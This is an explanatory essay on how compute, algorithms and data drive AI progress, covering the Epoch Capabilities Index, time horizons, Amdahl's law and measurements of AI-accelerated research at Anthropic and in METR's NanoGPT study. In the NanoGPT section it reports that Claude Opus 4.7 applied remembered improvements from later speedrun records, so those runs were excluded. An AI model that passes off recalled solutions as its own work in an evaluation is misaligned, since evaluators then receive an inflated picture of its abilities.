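The calculation can also inflate the figure. Suppose a technique adds 15 points to a score. If ten times the compute would also add 15 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If ten times the compute would add only 3 points, the gain is 10^(15/3), or 100,000. The second figure is larger because compute helps less on that benchmark, even though the technique still adds 15 points. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their highest estimates as implausible, including a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva combined with taking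 the most common answer from many attempts.

Forecasters nevertheless use such conversions to describe general progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that physical compute and better pre-training algorithms together raise effective compute more than tenfold a year. It adds improvements made after pre-training, citing Davidson and colleagues, and concludes that the best models improve as if physical compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year. The extra factor of about three may be a reasonable average across many techniques, but we can't use it to predict how much performance on any particular task will improve.

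### What determines how much carries over

Transfer is more likely when tasks share structure. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on some of the tasks in a category of reasoning problems and tested it on another task from the same category. Its performance improved in every category. Tasks can also share a method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model learned to write and run programs while solving mathematics problems. It then also did better in subjects such as physics and biology, where writing and running programs was also useful.

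Hernandez and colleagues measured the value of shared structure more directly by changing the pre-training data. When they replaced half of the ordinary text with code in other programming languages, k rose from 19,000 to 210,000, so the mixture transferred about 11 times as much as text alone when there was almost no Python for fine-tuning. By their formula, the advantage falls to about four times with 300,000 characters of Python, because the network can learn more from Python itself. They still considered the benefit of the other languages modest and concluded that training on Python was much better.

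Broad training data also helps, but partly because it includes more of the tasks used to test the model. Cheng and colleagues assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, predicting what programs do, and reading tables. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the whole collection averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for the best of three models trained on narrower data. On the two benchmarks outside GURU's six fields, this model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, slightly below the 39.6% and 19.8% of a model trained mainly on science and mathematics. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on GURU outscored its rivals on both, but by only 0.2 points on one.

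Training on several fields at once can also keep a model from getting worse at one field as it learns another. Yang and colleagues' model scored 88.1% in logic after training on logic alone, but 83.0% after further training on science. When the model trained on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 95.4% in logic, but about two points lower in mathematics than after training on mathematics alone.

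Often the most important factor was whether the training data included the target task. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern as Yang and colleagues. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other fields, while logic, predicting what programs do and reading tables needed training on their own examples. Both groups suggest that pre-training had covered the first set of fields better, which is plausible, but neither changed the pre-training data to test this. Familiarity with a field was also not enough for its hardest problems, as training in other fields helped much less with AIME competition problems than with easier mathematics.

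The clearest case is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. GURU includes such puzzles, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 39.4% on new ones. The three models of the same size trained on narrower data scored 1% or less. The 32-billion-parameter versions of two of these models scored 0.5% and 1.2%, though they take over four times as much compute to process each token.

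## What comparisons of released AI models show

Companies have released hundreds of language models trained with very different amounts of compute, and tests of these models cover far more tasks than any single training experiment. The results are hard to combine because most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, and each benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on advanced mathematics problems, for example, and two recent models might both get nearly everything right on an easy test.

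### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

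C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. We can then compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard ones, because other models have scores on both kinds. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so any relationship between the index and either of them comes from the scores.

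The scale is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The same gain on the index raises expected scores more on some benchmarks than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index therefore takes the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

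Models good at one kind of test have usually been good at others, so a single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

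However, this is weak evidence of transfer between tasks. A company that trains a model on mathematics, programming and science will raise all three scores even if training on each subject doesn't help with the others. Ho and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are often unrealistic, so the index may not reflect weaknesses in ordinary work.

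### Fifteen points for ten times the compute

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of released models against the natural logarithm of their training compute and found a slope of about 6.5 points. Because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of 6.5 × 2.3, or about 15 points.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores about 15 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023, when the later model can reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores another 16 points higher. These comparisons illustrate the size of a 15-point gain, but they do not show that ten times the compute produced it.

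As with chess ratings, adding points on the index multiplies a ratio, in this case the ratio of marks gained to marks lost on a benchmark. Fifteen points, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, multiply this ratio by 3.3 on WeirdML and by 23 on ARC-AGI. The improvement therefore looks much less than proportional to compute on WeirdML and more than proportional on ARC-AGI.

### Compute and the length of tasks

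The index and METR's time horizon differ in a similar way. For the same models, the index rises in equal steps as compute multiplies, while the time horizon itself multiplies. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. The 15 points that go with ten times the compute would then be three doublings, so among released models the time horizon would be about eight times as long, which is close to proportional. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to the same relationship gives a horizon about ten times as long.

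*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that between 2018 and 2025, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew almost in proportion to the company's total compute for research and development, which includes training and experiments. But OpenAI changed its algorithms many times in those years.

To hold the algorithm nearly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, made with much the same methods. They estimated that

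log(time horizon) = constant + 0.454 × log(training compute)

At this rate, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, which would extend a one-hour horizon to about 2 hours and 50 minutes. Making the horizon ten times as long would take about 160 times the compute.

The evidence for this slope is limited. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they describe their direct measurements of the Llama models as less careful than METR's usual ones. The gains also levelled off among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, although the larger ones could have benefited from more. A correction based on the Chinchilla formula improved the fit of the straight line, but a curve with diminishing returns still fitted better. The researchers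 do not consider the result decisive because it rests on only two model families.

Comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of the contribution from better algorithms. If a tenfold longer horizon takes 160 times the effective compute, and a company has only ten times the physical compute, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 16. The near-proportional trend among OpenAI's models is therefore a poor guide to the effect of running one algorithm ten times faster.

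Compute may also have helped produce the better algorithms, because researchers use it to run experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecasts would be too pessimistic if human or AI researchers could find better algorithms without a matching increase in compute, which the model rules out by assumption.

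### Gains in units of human ability

Index points and hours don't show where a model stands in the range of human ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, attempts an estimate in those terms for AI systems that already match the best human experts. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, Greenblatt guesses that a company could run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviation measures how widely ability varies among people in a profession. If their abilities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average is better than 84% of colleagues.

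The extra copies and speed together provide 3.75 times as much work, well short of ten times, and the rest of the gain goes into ability. Greenblatt does not claim that this is the best way to divide up the improvement.

Greenblatt's figure for ability comes partly from exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with gains ranging from 0.5 on the SAT, a university entrance test, to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. He estimates that GPT-4 had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the one before, both in competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the ratio for the earlier step was probably similar.

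Other evidence points to larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play, suggests 2 to 4, though Greenblatt estimated this by eye from the training curve of a single run. He thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program could not search ahead during play. These comparisons are loose, since people with larger brains differ from others in more than the amount of computation.

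Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to his estimate and is unsure that standard deviations are the right unit. Equal steps in standard deviations are very unequal steps in rank. In a profession of two million people, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises someone from about 1,000,000th place to 300,000th, while moving from three standard deviations above to four raises them from about 2,700th to 63rd. He also considers a rule in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a system's rank by a factor of 20. He expects this rule to work better near the top of the human range but to underestimate progress beyond it, because no plausible number of human players would include one as good as the best Go programs.

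Greater ability may also bring smaller returns in some fields. The best researchers at AI companies seem to get far more out of the same computers than typical researchers do, which suggests that returns in AI research stay high up to the top of the human range. Greenblatt applies his estimate to a millionfold increase in effective compute, which would leave AI systems about six standard deviations above the best people. No one has observed ability at that level, so any estimate of the returns there is a guess.

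### Compute, algorithms and data changed together

The main weakness of the 15-point figure is that newer models usually had more compute, better algorithms and better training data. Relating capability to compute alone attributes the effects of all three to compute, which can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but it used only a fifth of the training compute, according to the estimate that Ho and colleagues use.

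The compute figures are also uncertain, especially for models released since 2024. Some models are trained on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. The compute figure for the small model's own training leaves out the compute the developer used on the larger one, so the small model appears to have needed less compute than it did.

Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models within the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. The average slope within families was 0.168 in their original units, compared with 0.22 across all models. They expected the 0.22 figure to be too high. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so the slope within families is about 9 points for ten times the compute. This conversion is approximate because Epoch AI now calculates the index with a different statistical method. The slopes for the three families ranged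 from about 7 to 11 points, and the researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 had the lowest.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Across released models | Within model families |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | about +15 points | about +9 points |
| Time horizon | about 8 times as long | about 2.8 times as long |

The second column is much closer to the effect of a speed-up, because the algorithm and the type of text stay nearly the same.

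Ho and colleagues also estimated how much the best models would have improved without more training compute. These models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, and about 0.3 units of that would have come from better algorithms alone. "Algorithms" here means everything other than training compute, including better data. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so better algorithms could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of the progress to nearly all of it.

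### Improvements that need large models

These calculations treat compute and algorithms as separate factors that multiply, so an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small model should do the same for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether real improvements behave this way. They trained networks of several sizes using a current version of the transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017. They compared it with a "retro" transformer without the later improvements, and with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

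Improvements that work equally well at every size produced little total gain in small models, and the advantage of some changes, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give the resulting estimates of pre-training progress as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, the first rate would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 8, and the second by almost 100.

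Gundlach and colleagues also count the change from Kaplan's training advice to Chinchilla's as an improvement that depends on scale. The two rules give increasingly different network sizes as compute grows, so following the wrong one reduces efficiency more in a larger run.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports tests of individual methods by a team at the University of Chicago. The team added the methods to a language model with 165 million parameters and calculated their compute-equivalent gain from the loss. Three methods that also help small models had a combined gain of about 3.5. One of the three, FlashAttention, is a pure speed-up because it performs the same calculation while moving less data within the chip. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and is valuable in large models, brought no gain in training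 at this size.

Josephson cites a gain of 10 to 50 times from the transformer at large scale. He suggests that improvements that need a lot of compute may account for about 99% of the total historical gain. The team's experiments do not establish that figure because they tested only one model size, so they could not show how the gains grow with size. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied partly on published work, and that the team measured loss rather than performance on useful tasks.

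He also gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that achieved strong results with a final training run of 2.8 million processor-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. However, Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best in large models. A company with very little compute might have gained much less from them.

This affects what a speed-up can do. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

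capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithm, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 100 while A stays at 1,000, capability jumps from 100 to 10,000. In this invented case, ten times the compute brings a hundredfold gain with no change to the algorithm, because the algorithm was already good enough to use far more compute than it had. The units are arbitrary, so the hundredfold figure is no forecast, but the example shows that a fixed algorithm's return to compute can depend heavily on the compute it starts with.

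Past algorithms may favour large scale because companies expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that would use it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers who faced a lasting limit on compute might find better methods for small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that researchers may not need large experiments to find methods that work at scale, because they can extrapolate from small ones. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now approach the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that the small experiments at leading companies still use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been a great deal of compute a few years ago.

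### Better algorithms or better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Cunningham and colleagues take this to include both better filtering of pre-training text and the large sums that companies spend on data for later training. If Millidge is right, part of the 15-point gain came from better training data, and a company that trained an old model faster on its old text would not get that part.

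Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 analysis by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that newer methods learn more from each piece of text, as if they had been given more of it. On this view, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of text. Kim and colleagues' experiments, in which a new recipe got far more out of the same 200 million tokens, support this idea.

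The two claims are partly compatible. Removing repetitive or useless pages also lets a model learn more from each token, so better filtering can look much like a better algorithm in records of past models. Researchers would have to train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new text to separate the two effects.

The distinction affects how long the gains can continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text is probably a one-time improvement, since a company can remove the bad pages only once. They are more optimistic about data for later training, such as reinforcement learning problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, because companies are only beginning to learn how to make such data and AI systems may be able to help.

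## What measurements of AI research work show about delays

Better algorithms and training data come from research, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. They have become much faster at some parts of the work, especially writing code. The overall speedup in research depends on the parts that have not become faster. People still choose which ideas to try, wait for training runs to finish, work out what the results mean and check new code before using it.

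### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends ten days of a 20-day project writing code and the other ten waiting for training runs. If an AI system writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the code took no time at all, the project would still take ten days, so even infinitely fast coding could at most double its pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share f of the original time becomes s times as fast, then

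overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows how many times as fast the whole project becomes.

| Share of the time sped up | That part 4 times as fast | That part 52 times as fast | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 4.64 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.48 | 14.65 | 20 |

Speeding up coding from 4 times to 52 times its original speed barely changes the project's overall pace if coding originally took 20% of the time, but more than quadruples that pace if coding took 95%.

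A faster training program reduces the time spent waiting. If coding and training both became ten times as fast, the 20-day project would take two days. In practice, some other step, such as deciding what to try next, would then take up most of the time.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the project stays the same. A laboratory can gain more than the formula implies if its researchers work on a second project instead of waiting while the first one trains, or if it switches to projects that need more code and fewer training runs.

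Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already run into such limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI systems were producing much more code, and that employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

### A 52-fold speed-up and a doubled pace

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

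The size of these figures depends on how inefficient the original program was. If a model cuts a program's running time from 52 minutes to one, the speed-up is 52-fold, but the same final program would count as only a fourfold speed-up if an engineer had already cut the time to four minutes. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up and considers the comparison between models more informative. Mythos Preview's figure was about 17 times that of Opus 4.

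Anthropic's research as a whole did not speed up nearly that much. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research rather than the company having more compute.

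In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research staff. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A system card describes a developer's tests of a model. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

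A higher outside estimate appeared the same week in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3.

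METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

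Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

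Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

When total progress doubles, the contribution from research may have more than doubled. Suppose half of the earlier gains came from growing training compute and half from research, in the form of better algorithms and data. If compute kept growing at the same rate, research would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. That would be a large increase, but far smaller than the 17-fold improvement on the coding test.

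### The NanoGPT speedrun

In 2026, METR tested AI agents on a training program that people had already improved many times. Agents are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Participants must use the same chips, but they may change the network, the learning rules and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

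METR wanted to find an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It first estimated how much an improvement costs when people make it. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which took them about 142 hours and brought a total improvement of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and used the interviews to correct the model's estimates. From this, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

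This figure is uncertain and probably too low. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that time is hard to estimate from the finished code. One of them had also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general, and METR did not count those hours.

Early in the project, until about the nineteenth record, each 1% improvement cost only around $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing techniques that other researchers had already developed. Later improvements cost more because contributors had to invent more techniques themselves, but the cost of each further 1% then stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

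METR gave six models the program behind record 78, which trained in 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The budget covered running the model and renting chips for its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. They had mistaken random variation in training time for improvement, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4%.

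The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on how much METR assumes people's improvements cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The largest figure exceeds the budget for a run, so it is an extrapolation. METR also thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to 32 processors and ran many avoidable experiments. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much, since the agents typically made their gains early and then slowed down.

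METR explains this slowdown by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may pick those apples more cheaply than a person, but running it twice as long does not double the harvest. Making it ten times as fast would clear the lower branches sooner but would not help it reach the higher ones.

This may also explain why the agents improved NanoGPT so little, while Mythos Preview made Anthropic's program 52 times as fast. Anthropic's starting program may have contained kinds of waste that NanoGPT's contributors had already removed from theirs. But the comparison is loose, because the models and the programs were different.

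The agents' improvements also seemed unlikely to carry over to other models. The project's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas worth adopting but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered them less useful elsewhere. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which METR considered too closely fitted to that target. Other work on NanoGPT has carried over. Developers have widely adopted Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters that was new when contributors introduced it there.

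Agents can also look better than they are if they remember other people's solutions. In earlier runs that started from a five-minute record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of them.

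The study covers only agents working alone. METR notes that agents might contribute much more by helping people than they do on their own, and that an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but hard to organise.

### What researchers report about their own speed

Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, so the company's records and surveys come closer to measuring that combined work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

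Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner.

Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. If they used to spend half their time coding, and every result needed the same amount of code, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either coding used to take more than half their time or they benefit from using more code for each result. In every model Kwa considered, coding agents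 alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

Kwa's argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In a reply to him, a reader described testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, the amount of code could rise eightfold with little effect on results.

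In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams on how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that in October, people using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what employees had reported a few months earlier.

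METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into answering the informal polls, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If half the company's work became 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the company's work overall would go about 1.8 times as fast. The October figure could be accurate for some tasks and still fit METR's estimate that overall progress has roughly doubled.

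People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Respondents to a 2026 METR survey reported gains of around twofold, and METR recommends great caution with that result too. It also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can perform worse with AI than without it.

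Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also collaborates on most of the remaining work, but these figures don't measure how much time that saves.

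### Choosing experiments and waiting for them

As coding becomes faster, choosing experiments and waiting for their results take up a larger share of research time. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help choose experiments. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

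The result shows that Claude improved, but not that it generally chooses better than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

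AI can also shorten delays caused by faults, though a training run that is working properly still takes as long as its calculations require. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

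While preparing the NanoGPT experiment, METR first gave each agent one machine with eight processors, then gave each one four machines and tools for running several experiments at once. The agents then waited less and used compute for their own reasoning at about twice the previous rate. METR calls this observation anecdotal, but if it is right, the agents had previously spent at least half their time waiting. The extra machines seemed to make their experiments only slightly more ambitious.

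The share of a research budget spent on experiments can vary greatly even for the same problem. In most of METR's agent runs, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost. By contrast, one human contributor spent about $3,000 on compute across 18 records, or less than $170 per record. According to the interviews, a typical record took 24 hours of work, which would cost $3,600 at METR's assumed wage. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

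NanoGPT is a poor guide to these costs for the largest models, because a complete run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that researchers may need millions of dollars of compute to test whether a new pre-training method works in a leading model. It expects other improvements, such as more efficient ways to run a finished model, to be cheap to test. Small trial runs can also sometimes substitute for large ones.

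Cunningham and colleagues say that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments, but that how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running models is among the biggest unknowns. Mint reports a related figure published by Anthropic, which used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026. That figure does not separate trial runs from the training of models for release.

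METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster also does not show whether experiment compute did. It therefore does not refute the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast that experiment compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress. If Anthropic's researchers had more compute for experiments and better AI assistants, both could have contributed to the acceleration.

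## Estimates of whether faster thinking can replace experiments

Suppose the researchers at an AI company began to think ten times as fast while its supply of chips stayed the same. They could plan each experiment more carefully and start the next one sooner, but they would not have the compute to run ten times as many. The speedup in AI progress would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments. To answer this question, several researchers have borrowed a formula that economists use to study how far workers and machines can replace each other.

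### The substitution formula and its ceilings

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, applies the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in algorithms, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so a company could make progress with either alone. Replacement gets harder as ρ falls. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and adding labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling.

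If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. The table gives the pace for several values of ρ, again with equal weights.

| ρ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
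| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Ten times the labour increases the pace by a factor of at most about three, even where there is no ceiling on the pace. When ρ is −1, the formula gives the same results as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on experiments. At higher values of ρ, researchers can make up for scarce compute by working differently.

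The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guess that leading AI companies spend 59–75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. If α were two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would fall from 5.7 to 2.8.

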